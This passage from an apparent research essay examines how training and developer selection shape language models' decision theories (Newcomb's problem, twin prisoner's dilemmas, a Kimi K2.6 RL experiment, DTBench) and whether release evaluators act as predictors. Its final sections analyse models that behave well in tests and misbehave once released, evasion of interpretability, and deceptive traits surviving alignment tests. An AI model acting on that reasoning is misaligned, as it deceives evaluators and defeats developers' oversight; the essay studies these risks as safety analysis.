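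A learner may also stop exploring. Bell and colleagues show that its final policy then need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that the acts it still takes are equally good, though an act it no longer tries could be better. Every policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, including constant one-boxing. A language model that never samples a two-boxing answer could therefore remain a one-boxer through a great deal of training. Developers can make use of this when choosing among checkpoints only if some are stuck at one-boxing and others are not.

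The theorem also does not restrict what a model does in states that training never visits. If a developer trains a model on mathematics and coding tasks that involve no predictor, the way the model treats predictors comes from pretraining or from how its other training generalises. Candidates can therefore differ in how they treat predictors even if they have thoroughly converged on the tasks they were trained on.

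Finally, some learners never converge. In Death in Damascus, a learner that puts nearly all its probability on the act with the highest estimate can't settle on the ratifiable policy, which is an even mixture. Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors with a penalty of 10 for losing, a reward of 1 for winning, and an opponent who plays the same mixture as the agent. The runs they plotted kept switching between acts, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues suspect that such learners can't converge in this game but haven't proved it. Checkpoints saved at different times in a run like this could have quite different policies.

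### Learners that do one-box

Other work seems to contradict these results. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) applied unmodified learning algorithms to Newcomb's problem and found that they learn the solution with the highest expected utility, which is to take one box when the predictor is accurate enough. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm that faces the problem repeatedly will converge to one-boxing because one-boxing gets it the money.

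The results are compatible, because the predictors respond to different things. With the payoffs of 5 and 10, the cases compare as follows.

| What the prediction follows | Result of one-boxing | Result of two-boxing | What a learner that compares acts comes to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's probability p | 10p | 5 + 10p | Two-box |
| The act itself, with accuracy α | 10α | 15 − 10α | One-box if α is above 0.75 |
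| The act in the previous round | Full box next round | 5 more now, empty box next round | One-box if a reward next round counts for more than half as much as one now |

In the second row, a learner that tries two-boxing usually finds the opaque box empty on that same attempt. Ordinary learning picks up the link between act and prediction because it shows in the rewards for individual acts. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of Newcomb's problem are like this and reduce to an ordinary Markov decision process. These versions assume that the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. Bell and colleagues find their own version more realistic for AI, since a program can at least act pseudo-randomly while someone with its source code can predict the probabilities behind its choices. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent who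 repeats whatever acts have gone well follows EDT, which explains why simple learners one-box when the predictor tracks their acts.

The third row is Kosoy's repeated problem in its simplest form. She added that if the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will converge to two-boxing, which agrees with the first row. Another commenter, abramdemski, objected that even with a predictor who learns from past choices, an agent who cares little about the future will two-box, although it would do better overall as a predictable one-boxer. Kosoy agreed about the behaviour but thought two-boxing was right for an agent with those preferences.

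An agent can also one-box against a predictor who reads its policy if it evaluates whole policies itself. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a list and follows the best. The transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. For a policy that one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so α = 0.5 is a random guess. Raising p from 0 to 1 gains 10(2α − 1) from the opaque box and gives up 1 from the transparent one, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55. The agent switched to one-boxing at that point. A learner comparing acts would find two-boxing better by 1 at every accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that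 training can produce such an agent, because the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

For language models, the result depends on whether the partner's or evaluator's response to the model affects individual attempts during training. If a simulated partner reads each answer and treats the model accordingly within the same episode, training can reinforce one-boxing directly, and training and selection do not conflict. If evaluators sample a model many times, form a view of it, and treat all its later answers based on that view, the first row applies.

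The grader's opinions can also affect which policy training favours. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise an overseer's score and finds that, depending on the situation, either the agent's decision theory or the overseer's describes its behaviour. If a grader marks "take one box" as the right answer to a written question, one-boxing earns the higher score, so training will favour it whether or not any predictor exists.

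### How closely the response must follow the variant

So far the predictor has responded to each variant separately. Evolutionary theorists have studied intermediate cases, in which an individual's treatment is imperfectly correlated with its type.

Brian Skyrms connected evolutionary game theory to decision theory in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). Standard models pair individuals at random, so defectors take over in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting does better whatever the partner does. Skyrms considered populations in which individuals tend to meet others of their own type. A type's expected success then depends on the probability of meeting each kind of partner given one's own type, just as an act's expected value in EDT depends on the probability of each outcome given the act. If the correlation is strong enough, cooperators can take over, although each would have done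 better by defecting against the same partner.

In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked which preferences evolution favours when people can't observe one another's preferences but tend to meet others like themselves. In their model, a stable preference gives weight 1 − κ to one's own payoff and weight κ to the payoff one would get if the other person acted the same way. The stable value of κ equals the degree of assortative matching, which is 0 when pairs form at random and 1 when everyone meets their own type.

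The same calculation works for variants. Let the predictor's expectation be r × pᵢ + (1 − r) × m, where pᵢ is the variant's own probability of one-boxing, m is the average among all the variants, and r is how closely the expectation follows the individual variant. The variant's score is then

10 × (r × pᵢ + (1 − r) × m) + 5 × (1 − pᵢ),

which rises with pᵢ only if r is greater than 0.5. The earlier scores of 6, 7.5 and 9 assume r = 1. With r = 0.2, the same three variants score 8.4, 7.5 and 6.6, and the developer picks the one that two-boxes most.

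Selection favours one-boxing only if r, which measures how closely evaluators track the variant in front of them, exceeds the cost of one-boxing divided by the value of the evaluators' response. With Nozick's original payoffs the threshold is only 0.001, because the agent gives up $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000. Working out which policy selection favours therefore requires estimating the stakes as well as r. If evaluators judge a model mainly by its developer's reputation or by earlier models, r may be low enough for selection to favour two-boxing, as training does.

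### Training and selection in one equation

When training lowers p and selection raises it, the net change in p depends on the size of each effect. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe evolutionary change, includes both effects. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies it to learning algorithms as well as to natural selection.

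Let wᵢ be variant i's share of the next generation relative to the average, so that w averages 1, and let Δpᵢ be the change that training makes to its p. Then

change in average p = Cov(w, p) + average of (w × Δp).

The derivation starts from the new average, which is the average of w × (p + Δp). Subtracting the old average of p leaves two terms. The first is the average of w × Δp, and the second is the average of w × p minus the average of p, which equals the covariance of w and p because w averages 1. The equation is true by definition, as Frank stresses, so it can't predict anything until someone supplies the numbers.

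The first term is selection among variants. In the Newcomb example, a variant's score is 5 + 5p, so the covariance between score and p across variants is 5 times the variance of p, which is positive whenever the variants differ in p. The second term is training, and Frank shows how to expand it by applying the equation again one level down. When the units are one variant's acts, the covariance between an act's reward and whether it is one-boxing is −5p(1 − p), which is also the average REINFORCE update. The score therefore covaries positively with one-boxing across variants but negatively within each variant.

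#### An example where training wins

Suppose the developer starts with the three variants at p = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, makes copies of each in proportion to its score, and then gives every copy one round of training. If a round of training multiplies the probability of each act by that act's reward divided by the variant's average reward, p becomes 2p²/(1 + p).

| p before | Relative share w | Change in p from training |
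|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.133 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.167 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.089 |

Selection raises the average p by 0.040 (the covariance between w and p), and training lowers it by 0.127 (the average of w × Δp is −0.127). Training's effect is about three times as large, so the average p falls from 0.5 to 0.413.

#### An example where selection wins

If the developer instead keeps only the highest scorer, its relative share is 3 and the others' shares are 0, so selection contributes +0.300. Training contributes only the winner's change, −0.089. The average p rises from 0.5 to 0.711, although training was as strong as before.

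This gain doesn't last unless the developer creates new variation. The remaining copies are identical, so the covariance in the next round is zero. After two more rounds of training, p falls to 0.44, below the three variants' starting average. To hold p near 0.8, selection must add about 9 percentage points per round of training. Picking the best of 16 variants can do that if their p has a standard deviation of 5 points and the score correlates perfectly with p, but not if the correlation is 0.1, as assumed earlier.

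Real developers run many training updates for each choice among models, which usually increases training's influence relative to selection, but only updates that affect the disposition matter. If training in the first example had moved each variant a hundredth as far, because the model seldom met a predictor, selection would have outweighed it about thirty to one. A few bits of selection over a release process can therefore favour one-boxing if training rarely affects the disposition, the variants differ in it, and the score reflects how others respond to each variant. They can't do so if training often includes the same Newcomb-like situation and runs close to convergence.

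#### Keeping the recipe instead of the weights

The calculation changes if the developer discards the trained weights and keeps only the starting point or the recipe. Frank calls this nonheritable learning, because what a model learns affects its score but doesn't pass to the next generation. He illustrates it with a simplified version of a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which a string of 20 bits succeeds only if it matches a target. A random string has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching. If each string can try random changes during its lifetime, strings that start closer to the target succeed more often and leave more copies of their original form. Learning therefore lets selection move the starting strings gradually toward the target.

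For a developer, the corresponding trait of a recipe is its models' p after training. Suppose two recipes both start at p = 0.5, and training leaves one at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, perhaps because the first uses a lower learning rate. Their models score 6.5 and 5.5, so the developer keeps the first recipe. Training still lowers every model's tendency to one-box, but across generations selection favours recipes under which it falls less. Methods that copy a strong model's weights over a weak one's during training, such as population-based training, do pass on what training changed, so the full second term applies to them.

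## Experiments on selection among whole models and on ordinary training

Population-based training selects among learners while they are still training, so it can show what happens when selection and training favor opposite behaviors. In a 2020 experiment, it preserved cooperation in very small learners whose own training pushed them to defect. In August 2026, another experiment used ordinary reinforcement learning to remove cooperation from a large language model. Neither experiment selected among language models trained this way, so we have only a calculation for that case.

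### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, started from a concern about recommender systems. If a developer scores a system on how well it predicts clicks, the system can raise its score either by predicting better or by changing its audience, for example by driving away users who are hard to predict. The researchers built test problems to find out which learning algorithms would raise their scores by the second method. They made the problems so simple that a learner able to use that method almost certainly would.

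In the main problem, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Its reward in each round depends on what it does now and what it did last time.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating in either row, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −1/2.

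Each learner had one parameter, which set its probability of defecting, and could not see its previous action. The inner loop was REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so only the current round's reward counted. A learner this short-sighted should come to defect, just as one that ignores the next round comes to two-box in the repeated Newcomb's problem. Krueger and colleagues counted defection as a pass because they wanted to know whether learners would stay short-sighted.

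Comparing whole learners reverses the ranking. If a learner cooperates with probability p and its policy changes slowly, it also cooperated last round with probability about p. Its average reward is then (p − 1)/2, which rises with p.

The outer loop trained many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranked them by their reward on the last step and replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their learning rates. It then made small random changes to all the learning rates. The rewards were the same as without the outer loop.

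### Population size and interval

Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Learners trained without the outer loop almost always ended up defecting, while those trained with it often cooperated when the population was large and the interval was short.

A larger population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, which the outer loop can copy. About two-thirds of learners began with a probability of cooperating between 27% and 73%, but the most cooperative of 10 would typically begin at about 82%, and the most cooperative of 1,000 at about 96%. Shorter intervals between rounds of copying also strengthen selection relative to training, because they allow more rounds for the same amount of training.

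Krueger and colleagues propose two reasons why copying favoured cooperation. If an interval has several steps, a learner that cooperates during it is likely to get a higher reward on the last step, so the outer loop favours cooperation for a later benefit that the inner loop doesn't take into account. But this can't explain why cooperation also appeared at an interval of 1, when the outer loop copied learners after every step. For that case, they point to a correlation between a learner's policy and its situation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to get the better rewards in the lower row of the table.

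They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate, earn 0 and receive no inner training. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 because it cooperated on the step before, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others. On the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 for the same reason, but the original one earns −1/2. The outer loop copies the new defector over the original, which makes no difference because both defect. According to the reward table, both then earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators. Switching to defection raises an agent's reward for only one step, which is too short for defection to spread.

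#### The control experiments

To separate the two explanations, the team ran two other algorithms, each with only one of the proposed causes. One used REINFORCE as the outer loop, too, and had it maximise total reward over the interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if a longer horizon was the cause.

To test the correlation alone, they used a Q-learner with no outer loop and a discount factor of zero. It kept an average of past rewards for each act and usually took the act with the higher average, with a 10% exploration rate. If the previous act were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly receives the rewards for repeated acts, which are −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.

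In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and its estimates for the two acts both stayed near −0.07. In the other runs it learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation persisted in the cooperative runs when the team extended them from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But it required starting the agent with one artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting and with its previous act set to cooperation. Without this start, the agent always learned to defect. So correlation alone can sustain cooperation, but in this learner the effect was fragile. These runs are compatible with the theorem on ratifiable policies, which covers only learners that eventually stop exploring.

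### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also tested context swapping, a way to stop the outer loop from favouring cooperation. Each learner plays in its own copy of the game but moves to a different copy after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the cooperator no longer gains an advantage over the others.

In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning runs with context swapping became mostly cooperative. Evaluators who judge a variant by its developer's earlier models have a similar effect, because the variant's good behaviour then mostly benefits its successors.

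Context swapping failed in a somewhat more realistic test, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The team trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. With copying, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted faster. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, those trained with copying changed their users more than those trained without it if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below.

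Context swapping did little to reduce these changes, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping doesn't suit this problem, because the simulated audiences become less alike over time and a recommender that has adapted to one may do badly with another.

### Why a single checkpoint pick is weaker

Population-based training applies selection to the same weights many times. Each round replaces the bottom 20% of learners with copies of the top 20% and leaves the rest unchanged. By the KL measure used earlier, that is 0.4 bits per round, less than picking the best of four. But if training and chance kept creating new differences between learners, 100 rounds could supply up to 40 bits, compared with about 5.5 for the hypothetical release process.

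The timing of selection also matters, because after each interval the outer loop can copy a cooperative learner before further training makes it defect. A developer who picks one checkpoint at the end of training can select only on the differences that remain by then.

Krueger and colleagues found little cooperation with small populations and long intervals between selections, and a single pick from a dozen variants resembles those conditions. Their learners also varied much more at the start than variants of one language model usually do. The experiment therefore shows that selection can overcome training when it acts often and on very different learners, but it gives little reason to think that one release decision could do the same.

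### Training Kimi K2.6 to defect against its copies

Training that changes how a language model acts might also change which decision theory it says is right. In August 2026, the research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported a test of this on Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI.

In a twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is a copy of the model with the same weights and prompt. In the basic version, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

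The experiment used 32 prompts that described the game in different ways. In one, two market stalls choose whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, the model writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi still reliably recognised the situation.

Kimi made 16 attempts at every prompt in each of 70 training steps, for a total of 35,840 attempts. The grader scored an attempt by its average payoff against the other 15 in its group. Training then reinforced each attempt according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. With the basic payoffs, a defector scores 17/15 (about 1.13) points more than a cooperator in the same group, however many of the 16 cooperate. If all 16 do the same thing, their scores are equal and the group has no effect on training.

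By the end of the run, training had converged on defection. In the sample answer to the market-stall prompt from the first step, Kimi held the price, reasoning that an identical copy would make the same choice. It did the same in the sample from step 35. At step 70, Kimi slashed the price because that paid more whatever the other stall did. It still recognised that its copy would reason the same way, but concluded that both would therefore slash.

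The average reward fell as Kimi learned to defect. Bell and colleagues' theory predicts this, since each update compares attempts against a fixed mix of opponents, but one reader took it as a sign that the algorithm was badly broken. Replies pointed out that developers can instead reward all the copies for their combined result. With the basic payoffs, cooperating always adds 1 point to that total, so the same kind of training would then favour cooperation.

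#### What changed in Kimi's views

When asked which decision theory is correct, Kimi named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before, based on 1,000 samples. The experiment also used the 130 attitude questions from DTBench, the decision-theory benchmark. Each answer counts as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from EDT only to CDT only, and 2 moved the other way. The net change of 22 was about 32% of the answers that agreed with EDT only before training.

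Most of the changes involved situations unlike the training game. Only 3 of the 24 answers that moved towards CDT were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were about a stag hunt (a game in which cooperating pays only if the other player does too), and 3 were abstract. General damage from training would be unlikely to move so many more answers in one direction than the other, and Kimi still correctly answered just under 90% of DTBench's questions about decision-theory reasoning.

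The size of the change depended on the question's wording. One DTBench question mentions a survey in which users of the forum LessWrong strongly favoured one-boxing, then asks whether the model agrees more with EDT or CDT. Over about 1,000 samples, training raised the share of CDT answers from 11.8% to 25.4%, a smaller proportional increase than for the open question. Before training, Kimi never called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational, but afterwards it did so in 18 of 20 samples. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, however, it answered no all 20 times both before and after training.

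The experiment used one model and a simplified setting designed to make the effect easy to observe. According to the note, developers are very unlikely to train production models on games so similar to the twin prisoner's dilemma. More general multi-agent training might push models towards CDT much less consistently, although developers could use far more of it. They might also easily cancel the effect by training models to have the attitudes they want.

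### What DTBench measures

A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created DTBench, and the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of its questions. Emery Cooper, another specialist, independently checked the capability questions, according to Cooper and colleagues. These questions cover, for example, what a given theory recommends in a particular case. Random guessing would get 40% of them right, according to Epoch AI, so a score of 70% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

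Some of the attitude questions measure only indirectly what a model would do. In one example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of the model card for Claude Opus 4.7, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more like CDT than EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, though someone who favours EDT could also think a warning unnecessary.

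The benchmark also doesn't separate EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), which many LessWrong users prefer. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in copies and predictions. FDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing in the standard Newcomb's problem, so an "EDT" answer on DTBench is often better understood as a rejection of CDT. When Kimi rejected CDT in the open question, it mostly preferred FDT or similar theories to EDT.

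Even cooperating with a copy doesn't show that a model follows EDT. If a model already knows that it cooperates 60% of the time, its next act gives it no further evidence about its copy, and EDT recommends defecting. If it instead knows that it always makes the same choice, but not which one, it can infer the copy's choice from its own, and EDT recommends cooperating. With the basic payoffs, EDT still recommends defecting if the model considers every cooperation rate from 0% to 100% equally likely.

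### What selecting among copies of Kimi would favour

The following is a calculation from the game's payoffs, since the Kimi experiment didn't select among whole models. Suppose a variant cooperates with probability c and plays against its own copy. With the basic payoffs, cooperating earns 2c − 1 on average and defecting earns 2c. The variant as a whole earns

c × (2c − 1) + (1 − c) × 2c = c.

A variant that cooperates 90% of the time therefore earns 0.9 on average, and one that cooperates 10% of the time earns 0.1. A developer who ranked variants by this average would keep the first. But that variant earns 1.8 when it defects and 0.8 when it cooperates, so training on individual attempts would make it defect more. Selection and training conflict here in the same way as in Newcomb's problem.

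Selection doesn't always favour full cooperation. In some of Kimi's prompts, a lone defector received 10 points instead of 2, which changes the variant's average to 9c − 8c². This average peaks at about 2.53 points when c is about 0.56, compared with 1 point for a variant that always cooperates. For these prompts, selection and training would both reduce cooperation in a variant that started near 100%, and would oppose each other only once it cooperated less than 56% of the time.

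Readers of the Kimi note proposed two ways to give selection more influence. One imagined several groups of models, such as Kimi, Qwen and Gemma, with defection spreading within each group while the most cooperative groups became more common overall. Another suggested evolution strategies, which make random changes to a model's weights and favour the changes that earn more. If both copies in a game receive the same change, the algorithm compares whole policies and could favour cooperation. The note doesn't report an experiment on either idea. The result of either would depend on how much the models differed and how much ordinary training happened between comparisons.

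### Simulating alignment tests as selection

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates selection among models without an inner loop. Its "models" are sets of abstract beliefs, each with a true value to the world and a signal on an alignment test. A belief with a negative value and a positive signal counts as deceptive. In each generation, models with higher test scores are more likely to be copied into the next, and in some versions random mutations replace some of their beliefs.

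Selection worked best when the signal correlated strongly with true value. In the basic version, where the two were uncorrelated, beliefs ended with an average value of −0.028, and 34.7% were deceptive, compared with an expected 25% at the start. With a perfect correlation, the average value was 0.398 and no deceptive beliefs remained. A stronger preference for high scorers sped up the population's shift but changed its final state little. This agrees with the earlier formula, in which the correlation limits the shift.

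Eicher also grouped the beliefs into benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10% of the initial beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 31.8% of the final beliefs counted as deceptive. Comparing these figures overstates the increase, because some beliefs in the neutral cluster have a slightly negative value and a positive signal, so they also count as deceptive from the start.

Mutation supplied new variation, which made strong selection more effective at raising test scores. At the strongest setting in that comparison, the average score was 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without. But with mutation, raising selection strength from its lowest to its highest setting slightly reduced true value, from −0.058 to −0.083.

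No single change to the tests improved every measure. Gradually making the signal a better guide to value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. On its own, updating the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value. Combining both changes with mutation raised true value and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points, with no clear change in test scores.

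These numbers come from assumed distributions and fixed, independent beliefs, so they can't predict how often a real gate passes a deceptive model. The simulation also has no predictors or reinforcement learning. It is mainly useful to an estimator for showing how repeated selection on an imperfect test can preserve traits the test doesn't detect.

### What current models say and do

Leading models mostly reject CDT when asked about Newcomb's problem. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* describes a blogger's informal test from mid-2025, which used one conversation with each of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. All nine chose one box, although Mistral Small did so only when pressed. More recently, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their favourite decision theory in all 100 samples, according to the Kimi note.

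The models' actions are less uniform. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, taking ten samples at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models, including Kimi K2.6, went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, but never at 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level, and cooperated only slightly more as similarity rose.

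Kundu and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. Maximising their own payoff was an important consideration for all of them, and concern for the players' combined payoff was rare. As similarity rose, the argument that similar players would make the same choice became more common. But some of the models' behaviour is hard to explain as careful reasoning about correlation. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise.

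### Why stated views don't identify the cause

One-boxing answers could come from pretraining text, but they differ from the most common view among philosophers. In a 2020 survey cited in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, 39% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 31% one-boxing. Among decision theorists, the figures were 73% and 20%. LessWrong users favoured one-boxing by 63% to 7% in a 2013 survey, and their many posts on the subject may have influenced the models more than philosophers' writing did.

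Models may also one-box because AI companies employ people who favour one-boxing, or because the companies copy one another's models, so that a bias in one spreads to the rest. *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* suggests that one-boxing may be easier to reach by reasoning in words. A reader of the Kimi note thought that models may be giving the answer they expect users to want, since people who ask about FDT tend to like it. Selection among variants could produce the same answers if developers favoured some trait correlated with one-boxing.

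Capability is linked to one-boxing, and Anthropic found a similar link between capability and attitudes closer to EDT when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. These links don't show whether selection or training is responsible, because developers both select and train for capability. Better models may also simply understand the arguments differently.

The Kimi experiment suggests that if developers already used a lot of training that rewarded models for defecting against their copies, their models would move towards CDT. One of DTBench's developers reads the current trend as evidence that companies don't yet do much of this training. Pretraining, cooperative multi-agent training and selection remain possible causes of the preference for one-boxing.

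A final version of a model that one-boxes might have done so since pretraining, learned to during post-training, or been the only candidate that did. Identifying the cause would require comparing the same variant's answers before and after training, and comparing the answers of variants that the developer kept and dropped. Published evaluations rarely provide the data for either comparison. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation, but its results come from the final versions unless it specifies otherwise.

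## Whether evaluators are predictors in Newcomb's sense

A developer decides whether to release a model before the model can do what the developer wants to prevent, just as Newcomb's predictor decides before the agent acts. Release decisions can therefore favour policy-level behaviour, but only if they depend on what a model would do after release and not just on how it acts in the test.

### The conditions

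An evaluator is a Newcomb-like predictor of a model's behaviour after release if

- its decision depends on what the model is disposed to do,
- it settles the decision before the model acts,
- the act cannot change the decision, and
- it tells dispositions apart better than chance.

Whether the two timing conditions are met depends on the decision. The decision to release a model meets both, because nothing the model does later can undo its release, but the decision to keep it in service meets neither. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because of how it behaved in use. A company can therefore be a predictor when it releases a model and an ordinary supervisor afterward.

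Whether an evaluator meets the other two conditions depends on its method. Behavioural tests reflect a model's disposition only to the extent that the model acts in tests as it would after release. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) argues that all evaluation assumes this consistency, and that the assumption may fail for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

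Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, could in principle do better. A tool that read a model's whole policy would put the evaluator in the position of a predictor who reads an agent's source code. But Kovařík and colleagues think their worries about testing could apply to interpretability too. Evaluators who use interpretability may be harder to deceive than those who use benchmarks, but a system might still learn, or evolve, to make its internals less informative. If developers penalise whatever the tool flags as deceptive, they may train a model that deceives without being flagged. None of the release decisions described earlier relied mainly on interpretability.

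A third method directly forecasts behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies as their forecast. This method fits the first condition best, because the new model faces the kind of request it will get after release.

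### A release model

Suppose some candidate models, the keepers, would follow their instructions after release, and the rest, the breakers, would not. The evaluator releases each keeper with probability q and each breaker with probability 1 − q. Being released then multiplies the odds that a model is a keeper by q/(1 − q), so any q above 0.5 raises the keepers' share. If half the candidates are keepers, they make up 60% of released models at q = 0.6 and 80% at q = 0.8.

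Now suppose that a model values its release at 10 and misconduct after release at 2 more.

| | Chance of release | Value if released | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper | q | 10 | 10q |
| Breaker | 1 − q | 12 | 12(1 − q) |

Keepers do better on average if 10q > 12(1 − q), which means q must exceed 12/22, or about 0.55.

The thresholds differ because breakers gain the extra 2 only after the evaluator has decided, so it makes release more valuable to them without getting more of them released. At q = 0.52, the gate turns an even mix into 52% keepers, even though breakers earn more on average (5.76, against 5.2 for keepers). A developer who ranked variants by everything they earned, as in the earlier Newcomb examples, would favour breakers at this accuracy.

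If release is worth V and misconduct adds m, the agent's threshold is (V + m)/(2V + m). It rises to two-thirds when misconduct is worth as much as release. With V = 10 and m = 2, the threshold is about 0.55. In Newcomb's problem with the same values as prizes, it is 0.6, because a two-boxer collects the small prize even when the opaque box is empty, while an agent that breaks the rules gets nothing if the developer withholds it.

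Real gates usually pass most models, so the two kinds may have similar chances of release. Suppose a gate passes 95% of keepers and 85% of breakers. If half the models are keepers before the gate, only 53% are keepers after it. Breakers average 10.2 and keepers 9.5, so a model that wanted both release and misconduct would do better as a breaker. With these values, keepers would do better only if their chance of release were more than 1.2 times the breakers' chance.

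#### Why misconduct is still the better act

Once the developer has released a model, the model's total is 12 if it misbehaves and 10 if it behaves well, however accurate the evaluator was. CDT therefore recommends misbehaving. EDT does too if the model knows it has been released, because its act then gives no further evidence about the developer's decision to release it.

The model is then in the same position as an agent facing two transparent boxes. In the standard Newcomb's problem, Neal requires that nothing the agent knows should change how likely it thinks the prediction is to match its choice. In his example, an oracle asks a game-show contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. A model that can see it is talking to real users likewise knows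 what the evaluator decided.

A gate that favours keepers therefore doesn't necessarily favour EDT. It favours policy-level behaviour, which isn't ratifiable here, and it also favours models that have no wish to misbehave. As a result, the gate can greatly increase the share of policy-followers among models that would like to misbehave while barely changing their share overall. In a pool where 60% of models have no wish to misbehave, 10% would like to but follow the best overall policy, and 30% would misbehave once released, a gate with q = 0.8 raises the policy-followers' share from 25% to 57% among models that would like to misbehave, but only from 10% to 13% overall.

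### Ordinary incentives before and after release

One objection is that none of this requires a predictor. A model's behaviour in a test helps cause the later release decision, so a model that follows CDT and wants to be released has a straightforward reason to behave well in the test.

This is true during the test, but the incentive ends when the test does. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) describe an AI that knows whether it is being tested or deployed. It does whatever gets it deployed, then does what it prefers. Aligned and misaligned systems both pass, so the result doesn't distinguish them. In the release model, a misaligned system that passes this way is a breaker that looks like a keeper, and a pool full of them pushes the gate's accuracy back towards chance. An evaluator acts as a predictor only insofar as the test gives evidence about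 conduct after the test.

Developers can also give a model causal reasons to behave well after release. Suppose they would detect misconduct with probability d and withdraw the model, which would then lose 8 units of the value it expects from staying in use. A model that follows CDT would keep to its instructions if 8d exceeded the 2 units it would gain from misconduct, that is, if the chance of detection were greater than one in four. Where monitoring is this good, a model's obedience is little evidence of which decision theory it follows.

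#### Who supplies the decision theory

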